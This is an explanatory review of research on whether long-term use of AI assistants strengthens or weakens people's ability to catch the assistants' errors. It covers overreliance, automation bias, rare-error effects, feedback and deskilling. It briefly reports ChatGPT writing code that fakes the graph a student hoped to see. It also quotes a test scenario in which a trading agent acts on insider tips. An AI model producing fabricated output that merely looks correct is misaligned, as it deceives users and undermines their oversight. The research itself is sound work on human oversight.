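# Measuring whether months of using an AI assistant improve or erode users' ability to catch its errors

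## What error detection is, and why task accuracy does not show it

People who work with an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude have to decide whether to accept each output. Part of that decision is error detection, which means telling the assistant's wrong outputs from its right ones. It matters to safety researchers and employers because much of the oversight of AI systems still ends with a person reading and approving an output. Many experiments on error detection last an hour or a day, but people use the same assistant for months or years. Over that time they may learn where it goes wrong, or they may stop checking.

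Suppose a paralegal has an assistant summarise a hundred contracts a month, and she corrects any mistakes she notices before filing. In January the assistant gets 20 summaries wrong and she catches 10 of them, so 10 faulty summaries reach the files and her accuracy is 90%. In July only 5 reach the files and her accuracy is 95%. Perhaps she has learned that the assistant muddles dates, so she now catches 15 of the 20 it still gets wrong. Or perhaps the vendor has released a better model that gets only 6 wrong, and she has grown so used to good summaries that she catches 1 of them.

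If *e* is the assistant's error rate and *c* is the share of errors that she catches, her accuracy is 1 − *e*(1 − *c*), assuming that she repairs everything she catches and never spoils a correct summary. The July figure could be either 1 − 0.20 × 0.25 or 1 − 0.06 × 0.83. Both come to about 0.95, so accuracy alone can't show which combination of *e* and *c* produced it. If the firm then took on an unfamiliar kind of contract and the assistant's error rate went back to 20 in a hundred, a paralegal who catches three errors in four would let 5 through, while one who catches one in six would let about 17 through.

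Even a measured fall in *c* would not necessarily mean that users had become worse at catching errors. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that the errors of more capable systems are harder to detect because the outputs around them are more convincing. The six mistakes left in July may be harder to spot than the twenty in January, so a paralegal who had lost no skill could still miss most of them.

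### Detecting errors, doing the task, and bothering to check

A user's *error-detection skill* is the ability to tell the assistant's wrong outputs from its right ones. This skill can improve even if the user checks no more often and gets no better at the task itself. Once the paralegal discovers that the assistant confuses renewal dates with termination dates, she looks at the dates first, but she compares no more summaries with their contracts than before and could not write a better summary herself.

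*Unaided skill* is the ability to do the underlying task without AI. A shop owner who lets an assistant write his spreadsheet formulas for half a year may forget how to write them. But he still checks the sheet's total against his bank statement every week, as he always has, and notices when the two disagree.

The *checking rate* is how often a user tries to verify an output. If a student normally opens the sources behind an assistant's answers but skips them in exam week, her checking rate falls. She could still recognise a bad citation just as readily if she looked at it, and she could still write her essay without the assistant.

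Unaided skill and error-detection skill often go together, because a person who could have done the work can compare the output with what they would have produced. But a skilled person can still miss serious errors. Ibrahim and colleagues recall the lawyers who presumably knew how to look up a case, yet filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up.

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a user flags as wrong. It depends on how often the user checks and how well they recognise mistakes when they do. A paralegal who checks every sixth summary and catches every mistake in it has about the same catch rate as one who checks every summary but recognises only one mistake in six. The first paralegal needs more time or a reminder to check, but a reminder wouldn't help the second, who already checks everything and needs to learn what to look for.

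### Overreliance, underreliance and appropriate reliance

*Overreliance* means accepting the assistant's output when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, writing about automation in general, called these failures misuse and disuse. Reliance is appropriate when a user accepts the right outputs and rejects the wrong ones. The definition needs both conditions because a user who rejects everything never overrelies but gets no benefit from the assistant.

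These words describe what people do. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish them from trust, which is a state of mind, and note that a user may rely on a system for reasons that have little to do with trusting it, such as saving time. Overreliance alone does not show that a user lacks the skill to catch errors. A user who accepts a wrong output may not have checked it, may have checked it and missed the error, or may have doubted it and accepted it anyway.

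Researchers have often measured reliance as agreement, the share of cases in which a user's final answer matches the AI's. But this also counts users who would have made the same mistake alone, and who therefore did not rely on the AI. Some experimenters avoid this by collecting an answer before they show the advice and counting how often people switch. This method works best when the advice is a single label. A contract summary can be right about nine clauses and wrong about the tenth, and a user can accept some of it, rewrite some of it and overlook the rest.

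### Automation bias and complacency

Engineers met this problem decades before language models existed. In process industries such as chemicals and power, automatic controllers took over the routine work and left a human operator to watch for the rare failure. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators do not monitor a controller effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. She added that making them keep a log helps little, because people can copy down readings without taking them in. She drew on vigilance experiments going back to 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a source of information for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened.

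Bainbridge was equally worried about unaided skill. An experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may handle the plant like a beginner when he has to take over. The people who monitored plants in her day had once operated them manually, and they relied on skills that she did not expect the next generation to have. Something similar may be true of today's users of AI assistants, most of whom learned their work without one.

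Two other terms, *automation bias* and *complacency*, come from aviation. Automation bias is an operator's tendency to defer to an automated recommendation over their own correct judgement. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues used the term as the title of their 1998 study of decision making in high-tech cockpits. Complacency is monitoring a system too little because one trusts it. Researchers mostly treated the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the studies of both and proposed a single model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

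Complacency should appear as a falling checking rate, which a developer might see in records of what users click. Those records can miss automation bias, because it can affect even a user who has opened every source.

### How an average can hide a loss

The paralegal is invented, but the same masking appears in real data. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions like those a human overseer of AI might face. Some were about whether an AI's last message was deceptive, some about whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, and some about plain facts. At least three raters answered each question without help, and at least three answered it with each of two kinds of AI assistance. The researchers treated the most common answer in each group as the verdict of a small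 committee.

In one kind of assistance, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed up to three candidate answers with a short rationale for each, and the rater chose. The candidates appeared in random order, without the model's confidence in each. Shi and colleagues wanted to know whether seeing alternatives would help people recognise when a favoured answer was wrong. In the other kind, Google's Gemini 3 Flash broke the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The researchers then sorted the questions by whether the same model had answered them correctly on its own.

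| Assistance | Committee accuracy, all questions | Where the model was wrong | Where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

The small change in the top row is the sum of two large, opposing changes. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the questions. The gain on those questions adds about 4.8 points to the average, and the loss on the other 34.7% subtracts about 5.6. Of the roughly 1,370 questions Sonnet got wrong, committees answered about 500 correctly without help and about 280 when shown its candidates. The bottom row is more worrying for a developer because overall accuracy went up, so a team that tracked only the average would have released the subtask interface as an improvement.

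The average can hide cases where raters accept a model's wrong answer. In one, a trading agent bought shares after insider tips and told its manager that it had "considered the possibility" in its decision. The answer key labels the message not deceptive because it discloses the tips' role. Three unassisted raters agreed, with confidence of 75%, 75% and 50%. Three others saw both answers among Sonnet's candidates, and all chose Sonnet's favourite, "deceptive", with generally lower confidence of 50%, 25% and 50%. Across the deception questions, when Sonnet's favourite was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

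Results on the robot questions suggest a slightly different effect, in which raters may have become more willing to approve plans in general. With Sonnet's candidates, accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2%, while accuracy on safe plans rose. Distinguishing this shift from a reduced ability to tell safe plans from unsafe ones requires the signal-detection measures described later.

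Shi and colleagues call their comparison of conditions observational. They ran the conditions as separate online studies in July and August 2026 and have no record showing random assignment, so the groups may have differed in the kinds of people they included. Some groups were small, with 11 people supplying all the unassisted answers to the robot questions. The researchers did not follow anyone over time, so the difference between groups may not resemble the effect of months of use on one person. Correct answers are also only a proxy for catching AI errors, because the unassisted raters had no AI output to flag.

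The researchers also sorted the questions by the answers each model gave on its own, which were not always the advice that raters saw. On the factual questions, the standalone models could search the web and the assistants could not. Accuracy on these questions fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's candidates, although Sonnet with search gets about four in five of them right. Many of those raters probably followed bad advice, yet their errors count under "model right". The table may therefore understate the harm from wrong advice, at least for these questions.

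Data-handling errors can also make averages misleading. Shi and colleagues found that, on one set of factual questions, leftover early data had given the unassisted committees about seven votes each, while the assisted committees had three. Larger committees vote more accurately. On another set, their software had silently dropped a quarter of the unassisted answers because of how people had typed them. Either fault would have distorted the apparent effect of assistance, and the researchers corrected both.

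### Other people's errors and the assistant's errors

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (June 2026) reports a randomised experiment that seems to supply what the study by Shi and colleagues lacks. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours with a published social science paper, its data and its code. The teams had to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose further tests of the findings. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead.

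Human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced the results about equally often, at 94% and 91%. But human-only teams found more major errors, meaning errors that could affect a paper's claims, with an average of 1.70 per team compared with 0.74 for AI-assisted teams. Here too, a respectable score on the main task went along with weaker detection. The evidence is mixed, though. AI-assisted teams found slightly more minor errors, a difference that chance could explain. They missed a larger share of the errors that the organisers already knew about, but only by 4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 5 points lower to 14 points higher. They also used the ChatGPT models of 2024, so the results may not hold for newer models.

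More importantly for this question, the errors were in the original papers, not in ChatGPT's output. A team could miss one because its members spent the afternoon writing prompts, without ever accepting a false statement from ChatGPT. It could also miss one because its members accepted ChatGPT's mistaken assessment that the faulty code was sound and did not check again. Only in the second case would the team also have missed an error by the assistant. A count of errors found in papers does not distinguish these cases. Someone may be excellent at auditing code and poor at noticing when an assistant's summary of that code is wrong, or the other way round.

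In later focus groups, members of the AI-assisted teams told Brodeur and colleagues that they had needed their own expertise to resolve discrepancies between the AI's output and reality. The experiment did not measure error detection, for example by recording how often they resolved these discrepancies correctly.

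## Why detection could improve or decline with use

Months of using an assistant could change a person's catch rate for several reasons. The paralegal might learn where the assistant goes wrong by seeing its mistakes corrected, or learn nothing because nobody tells her which summaries were faulty. She might stop expecting errors once they become rare, forget how to read a contract closely, or trust the assistant too much to check its work. One embarrassing failure might make her suspicious of everything it writes. A firm that wants to help her needs to know which of these has happened.

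Two measures from signal-detection theory, a standard way of scoring yes-or-no judgements, help separate these processes. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well a user tells wrong outputs from right ones, regardless of how readily they flag outputs. The *criterion* is how much suspicion a user needs before flagging an output. If the paralegal's criterion rises, she catches fewer errors but also raises fewer false alarms. If her sensitivity falls, she catches fewer errors, raises more false alarms, or both.

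### Learning from feedback

People can quickly learn to judge an AI if they find out immediately whether it was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 online participants a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. Participants said whether the AI was correct and immediately saw whether they had judged correctly. Each person did this 50 times in about nine minutes.

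The dot counts were identical, so looking harder at the animation could not help. The AI was "correct" on half the trials, and the only useful clue was its stated confidence. For one group, high confidence went with correct verdicts in the ordinary way. A second group had an overconfident AI and did best by rejecting any verdict with less than about 75% confidence. A third group had an underconfident AI. For the fourth group, the AI was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence.

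Between the first ten trials and the last ten, accuracy rose from 62% to 86% with the ordinary signal, from 55% to 87% with the overconfident AI, from 62% to 88% with the underconfident AI, and from 42% to 69% with the reversed signal. Sensitivity increased in all four groups. With the ordinary signal, the share of wrong verdicts that participants caught rose from 52% to 82%, while their false-alarm rate fell from 28% to 10%. Greater suspicion alone would have increased false alarms too.

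The reversed signal was too much for many participants. In the last 20 trials, 44% of that group still failed to exceed 60% accuracy, compared with less than 15% of each other group. To explain this, Li and Steyvers fitted a model of how a participant turns the AI's stated confidence *s* into a personal estimate *p* that the AI is right:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w* · log(*s* / (1 − *s*))

Here *b* is baseline trust and *w* is the weight the participant gives to the stated confidence. After each trial the participant compares the estimate *p* with what happened and adjusts *b* and *w* in proportion to the difference. Suppose both start at 0.6, roughly where the typical participant began. The participant then estimates that a verdict stated with 90% confidence has about an 87% chance of being right. If that verdict is wrong, a participant who learns at the overconfident group's typical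 rate lowers *b* to about 0.2, and estimates 55% instead of 65% for the next verdict stated with 50% confidence.

To learn the reversed signal, a participant had to bring *w* below zero. Those who learned it reached −2.15 on average. The others ended near zero, which suggests that they stopped using the confidence figure without discovering that it was reversed.

All these participants learned to read a cue, because the tasks gave them no content to check. The paralegal might similarly notice that the assistant's summaries are often wrong when they hedge. This would raise her catch rate until the vendor released a model that hedged in different places. Researchers can test for this by mixing errors that carry the familiar cue with errors that don't. If she has only learned the cue, she will improve only on the errors that carry it.

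### When nobody reveals the right answer

Li and Steyvers note that learning would probably be harder if feedback came late or never. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with assistants that argued for their answers in conversation. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer. The students found out the right answer after every conversation.

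In the fifth conversation, 95% of students whose assistant had been right in all four earlier ones switched to its answer, compared with 80% when it had been right half the time and 61% when it had always been wrong. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 128 other students who were not told whether the answers were right, the assistant's earlier accuracy made little difference: the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

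The students felt least sure about these questions, and the two experiments took place at different times. A third experiment, with 420 students, addressed both problems. Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random. For the last conversation, they chose the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. About half the students had conversations, and the others saw only a one-line hint. The table shows the share of students in the conversation groups who abandoned their correct answer.

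| | Assistant always right until then | Assistant always wrong until then |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, so there is no sign that students without feedback adjusted to the assistant's record. Feedback reduced overreliance among students with the bad assistant. But the highest rate of overreliance in the table was among students who had received feedback on a good assistant. After seeing it proved right four times, two thirds of them gave up a correct answer when it made its first mistake.

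Feedback therefore taught these students how much to trust the assistant overall, which is different from teaching them which of its answers to reject. The first experiment suggests the same. In its last conversation, the assistant was right for about half the students, and they came to accept its answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. Li and Steyvers's participants could tell right verdicts from wrong ones because each came with a confidence figure that separated the two almost perfectly, which a fluent argument doesn't provide.

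Jones and colleagues doubt that ordinary use often supplies prompt, clear feedback, though they did not count how often it does. People tend to ask an assistant about things they don't know. The results of financial or career advice arrive late and have many causes, and some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer. Programmers get prompt feedback when faulty code crashes, but not when it runs and computes the wrong number. A paralegal given a wrong renewal date may learn of the error only after the contract has lapsed, if at all.

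Users can also get feedback by checking answers themselves. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students, 31 of whom described verifying a language model's output against another source. A user who stops checking loses her main chance to learn, as well as her chance to catch an error in the current answer. Her experience also becomes skewed, because every error she misses looks to her like another correct answer.

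If missing feedback is the problem, users' sensitivity to errors should stay flat however long they use the assistant. Evaluators could test this by showing the correct answers to a random half of users and checking whether only that half improves.

### Errors that have become rare

As assistants improve, a user may go days without encountering a mistake. Psychologists have long studied how people look for things that are rarely present, mostly through *visual search*, in which an observer scans a cluttered picture for a target. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested observers on displays somewhat like the X-ray images that baggage screeners inspect. Observers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when 1% did. Researchers call this increase in misses when targets are rare the *low-prevalence effect*.

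*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) replicated the result and offered a less alarming explanation. Observers looked for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and fruit. When a tool was present in 50%, 10% and 2% of displays, they missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools. Another ten observers could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed only 4%, 10% and 10% at the same three frequencies. Many misses were therefore made by people who had got used to answering "absent" and realised their mistake just after pressing the key.

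Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the effect among experienced radiologists. Fleck and Mitroff had expected radiologists to escape it because they spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. This matters here because a user who reads an AI's summary also works slowly. Over nine months, Evans and colleagues slipped 100 mammograms with known outcomes into the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service. About 1% of the cases that the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the cancers that the service had missed.

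The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, because in the laboratory the radiologists knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the difference in results, since people should try harder for patients they believe are real. Even so, the comparison can't isolate the effect of rarity as cleanly as an experiment that changes only how often cancer appears.

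Rarity appears to affect people's readiness to report a target more than their ability to see one. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found that observers' criterion for reporting a target was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift in criterion may be smaller. The largest effects came from small studies, which can mean that studies with weak results went unpublished, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

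The same meta-analysis complicates the case for feedback, because the criterion shifted more when observers heard after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, and people may learn to expect nothing. Two recent experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, on road hazards and on cancer cells, found the effect only with feedback. Users who seldom get feedback might therefore be less prone to the effect than laboratory observers.

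These studies tested people on finding objects, such as tools among toys, rather than errors in an assistant's prose. The pattern does extend beyond search, however. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people who label data for AI systems had fewer misses and more false alarms as the thing they were looking for became more common.

A particular kind of error can also be far rarer than errors in general. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed data from a game in which players search luggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A paralegal who is alert to muddled dates could still overlook an invented clause if only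 one in a thousand of the summaries she has read contained one.

If detection declines because errors are rare, a user's catches and false alarms should fall together and recover together once errors become common again. Laboratory studies of visual search have found a similar pattern. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect of rarity, including forcing people to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. A test full of errors could therefore hide the problem it is meant to find, because taking the test would make users more watchful.

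### Losing practice

If the paralegal stops reading contracts herself, her sense of what a good summary should contain may fade, and she may miss mistakes even when she looks for them.

Jones and colleagues provide indirect evidence that knowledge protects people from being misled. They pooled their experiments and compared how often a model succeeded when it argued for true and for false answers. Among participants who had been 50% confident in their own answer, the model succeeded almost equally often whether it was right or wrong. Among those who had been 90% confident, it succeeded about 17 percentage points more often when it was right. Confidence mainly protected participants whose first answer was correct, so stubbornness alone does not explain the result. If users who once had good reason to be confident are left guessing after months of delegation, they could lose this protection.

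Twenty of the 36 students whom Viana and colleagues interviewed described some loss of skill or thinking ability, and 28 said they relied on the tools too much. These are self-reports, with no earlier measurement to compare them with. The next section covers field studies, which provide stronger evidence of skill loss.

Users who lose practice should first do worse on tasks without AI, and then catch fewer of the errors that take expertise to see. Loss of practice should have less effect on errors that anyone can find by comparing two documents. If the shop owner has forgotten how to write formulas, giving him more time and telling him to check everything would not help him find a faulty formula whose total looks right. A refresher course in spreadsheets might help, and evaluators could offer one to a random half of users to see whether their catch rate recovers.

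### Growing trust

Jones and colleagues found that trust mostly started high and fell when people saw evidence of mistakes. They had expected users to start out wary and grow more trusting as the assistant proved itself. Their fourth experiment used GPT-5 and recruited participants from the general public. In the first conversation where adviser and participant disagreed, 83% of participants advised by the model adopted its answer, compared with 50% of those advised by another person. Participants did not know which kind of adviser they had, although nearly all who had the model guessed correctly afterwards.

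Trust may still have some room to grow. Four conversations with an always-right model raised the rate from 83% to 90%, a difference that could be chance. But most of the model's answers were true in the first conversation, and only half were in the last. Jones and colleagues added a fairer comparison after the fact, which gives an increase from 74% to 90%. Five short conversations with feedback can't show what happens over six months in which an assistant is nearly always right and nobody confirms its answers.

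Checking less can be reasonable. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which fully checking a financial statement takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours (600 minutes), so checking every statement saves time only if more than 4.5% (27/600) contain an error. A user who stops checking when the error rate drops to 2% may be using her time well. The danger is that the rate will rise again and she will go on as if it were still 2%.

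The same work includes an experiment on this danger, though with an AI model as the reviewer. Errors were present in 30% of the drafts, but the reviewer looked up about seven fewer figures when the researchers told it that the rate was 3%. It missed more errors only because it checked less, since it corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed. The result is not direct evidence about people, but it shows how pure complacency would appear in data, as a lower checking rate with no loss in the ability to recognise an error after looking.

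Evaluators can look for this pattern in people by comparing a test in which users choose when to check with one in which they must check every output. If the catch rate recovers in the second test, the users had stopped looking for errors. If it stays low although they have the skill, they may be showing automation bias, deferring to the assistant over their own judgement. In that case, they should catch more errors when the same outputs are labelled as coming from an unfamiliar tool. The effects of trust and of errors being rare are hard to separate completely, because trusting an assistant partly means expecting few errors from it.

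Questionnaires are a poor substitute for such tests. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who received no feedback used a seven-point scale to rate how often their assistant was incorrect. Students with the always-wrong assistant gave it 4.0 and those with the always-right one gave it 3.0, but both groups followed the advice equally often.

### The shock of a discovered failure

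The processes described so far are gradual, but one bad experience can change a user's habits within a day. Viana and colleagues describe a doctoral student, P33, who analysed data in the programming language R and had ChatGPT do the coding for much of a two-year period. P33 eventually forgot how to set up a data frame, the basic table in which R holds data.

P33 then spent two hours trying to get ChatGPT to perform a complicated data operation that P33 didn't understand well enough to describe. Afterwards, P33 learned the operation from documentation and videos in thirty minutes. Soon after, P33 noticed that a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it. ChatGPT had written a function that generated the output P33 hoped to see, and P33 had accepted the code without noticing. From then on, P33 turned first to Google Scholar, documentation and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site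 for programmers, and used ChatGPT only as a last resort.

P33 mainly describes delegating less, rather than getting better at detecting errors. A person who accepts fewer outputs lets fewer errors through, even if they are no better at spotting them. P33 may also have become better at reading R code after going back to the documentation, but nobody tested this. The account comes from a single interview, and P33 may have described two years of habits and chance events as more orderly than they were.

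Other evidence suggests that such shocks have limited effects. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students learned after each conversation that the assistant had been wrong, and the share who switched to its answer fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. On the final question, where they had felt unsure from the start, 61% still switched. In the interviews, 25 of the 36 students described losing trust, and 22 had stopped using a model for particular tasks while keeping it for others. P33 also still worried about handing over too much thinking.

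After discovering an error they had missed, users should check much more often and need less evidence to reject an output (a lower criterion). They would then catch more errors but also reject more good outputs. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell good outputs from bad ones, might not change. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because people who discover failures tend to be those who check. Evaluators could avoid this by revealing a missed error to a randomly chosen group of users and testing all users in the following weeks.

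Several of these processes will often occur together, and two with opposite effects could leave the catch rate unchanged. The table therefore pairs each process with a change in the test that should affect that process more than the others.

| Process | Predicted change over months | Distinguishing test |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Sensitivity rises, with more catches and no more false alarms | Include errors without the familiar signs; users who learned only a cue will miss them |
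| Missing feedback | Sensitivity stays flat despite long use | Reveal right answers to a random half of users; only that half should improve |
| Rare errors | The criterion rises, with fewer catches and fewer false alarms | Make errors common for a while; catches and false alarms should both recover |
| Loss of practice | Unaided skill falls, then sensitivity to errors that take expertise to see | Require a full check with ample time; the misses should remain until users practise again |
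| Growing trust | The checking rate falls, or users accept outputs despite their doubts | Require a check of every output, then put another tool's name on the same outputs; catches should recover in one or both |
| A discovered failure | The checking rate and false alarms jump suddenly, and may fade later | Reveal a missed error to some users at random and compare them with the rest over the following weeks |

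## What studies over time have found

A direct test would follow users for months and repeatedly ask them to judge outputs that contain the assistant's own mistakes. Several research teams have done part of this. Some followed people for a month or a year, but tested them on detecting fake news or polyps, or asked them how their skills had changed. Others randomly assigned people to work with or without an AI, which gives better evidence of cause, but most tested them within the hour. None of these teams measured how well people caught the assistant's own errors over time, so their results are only indirect evidence about that skill.

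### Spotting fake news after a month of AI help

A four-week experiment on news comes closest to answering the question. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) paid people in the US and the UK to judge whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or AI-generated. They recruited 105 people, of whom 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, leaving 67 for the analysis.

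Each participant did three sessions, at weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, the participant first judged four items alone, two real and two fake, then discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could search Google, and had instructions to argue for the correct verdict. Finally, the participant judged four new items without the chatbot. In weeks 2 and 4, the opening items therefore measured unaided skill two weeks after the last conversation, and the closing items measured it a few minutes after that session's conversation.

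Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by 21 points on average. When participants started with the wrong verdict, they changed it in 81% of conversations. But accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Accuracy on the items at the start was 6.8 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

It matters which of these two figures is right. If a month of use had eroded people's skill, they should have done worse from the start of the week 4 session. If the conversations only left them tired or passive for a while, the loss should appear at the end of a session and be gone by the next. Rani and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for at least part of the decline, and suggest that participants recovered somewhat between sessions.

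The estimates are too imprecise to settle this. The 95% confidence interval for the change at the start of sessions runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so it includes no change and, at its edge, a loss as large as the one at the end of sessions. The two estimates differ by 8.5 points, but each has a standard error of a little over 4 points, so the difference could also be due to chance.

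The decline in accuracy at the end of sessions came almost entirely from fake items, on which accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items barely changed. Participants caught fewer fakes without raising fewer false alarms, which in signal detection terms points to lower sensitivity. But the estimate for real items is imprecise enough that accuracy on them could have improved by several points, so a shift in criterion, meaning a greater tendency to call items real, may have contributed. The rarity of fakes can't explain the decline, because half the items were fake throughout.

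Rani and colleagues acknowledge that no group did the same three sessions without the chatbot. Each session lasted about 40 minutes, and participants reached the last four items after exchanging around nine messages with the chatbot about each of the previous four. Participants who knew the routine by week 4 may have hurried through those last items. A comparison group would have shown how much performance declines from boredom alone.

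The test was also short, with only four items in each part of a session. A single answer therefore moves a person's score by 25 points, which is one reason for the wide intervals. Rani and colleagues divided 49 items among the sessions, and their model adjusts for differences between people but not between items, so a harder set of fakes in week 4 would also have looked like a loss of skill. They report 1,512 ratings for each part of the sessions, but 67 people judging four items three times would produce 804.

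For this report, the experiment's biggest limitation is how the researchers chose the items. They began with 55, ran their chatbot on all of them, and removed the six it misjudged. This made sense for an experiment on correcting false beliefs, because it avoided persuading participants of falsehoods. But it also removed the only items on which participants could have shown skill at catching the chatbot's errors. On the rest, a participant who accepted whatever the chatbot argued would have done very well. The experiment measured whether people could spot fakes made by other systems, and could not detect overreliance on the chatbot itself.

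Participants' accounts were a poor guide to their progress. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 as initial sceptics who came to think the AI had taught them something. One of them complained in week 0 that the AI cited no sources, then said in week 4 that it had taught them to cross-check stories against credible sources. But the group's unaided scores had not improved. The classification is also loose, since one participant, P48, appears as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

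### Finding polyps without the AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor steers a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, some of which can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video live and draw a box around anything that resembles a polyp. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

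Their study covered four centres in Poland and 19 experienced endoscopists, the doctors who perform these examinations. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, it compared 795 procedures from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The doctors performed all of these procedures without AI. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

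Budzyń and colleagues concluded that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. The study included no doctors who worked without AI throughout, and the two periods could have differed in other ways, such as the season or the mix of patients. The mix matters because the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over. The association with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

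A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This is a rougher measure than counting adenomas because it relies on the doctor's estimate of size and needs no laboratory confirmation. An odds ratio below 1 in the table means that detection became less likely.

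| Doctors | Detection before AI | Detection without AI later | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4%, while still using AI in other procedures | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2%, after the AI was gone | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3%, after the AI was gone | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

Most of the apparent improvement in the last row comes from a change in which doctors did the procedures. Three of the seven less experienced doctors, who had found the fewest polyps to begin with, performed only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the final phase, so their colleagues made up more of the later average. The odds ratio adjusts for which doctor did each procedure, and at 1.03 it shows almost no change.

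The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and it overlaps with the Polish interval. Pedersen and colleagues also point to timing, since the Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures during the months when researchers tested them without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A habit of looking less carefully might fade once doctors stop using the software. This would fit the pattern Rani and colleagues suspected, in which people do worst just after using the AI and then recover.

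Neither study can separate the effect of AI from the effect of time. For the less experienced Norwegians, the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, and ordinary practice could have made up for some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same objection to work by Okumura and colleagues, who found that detection without AI held steady over three years. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five randomised trials, calls unaided performance after training with AI the priority question for future research.

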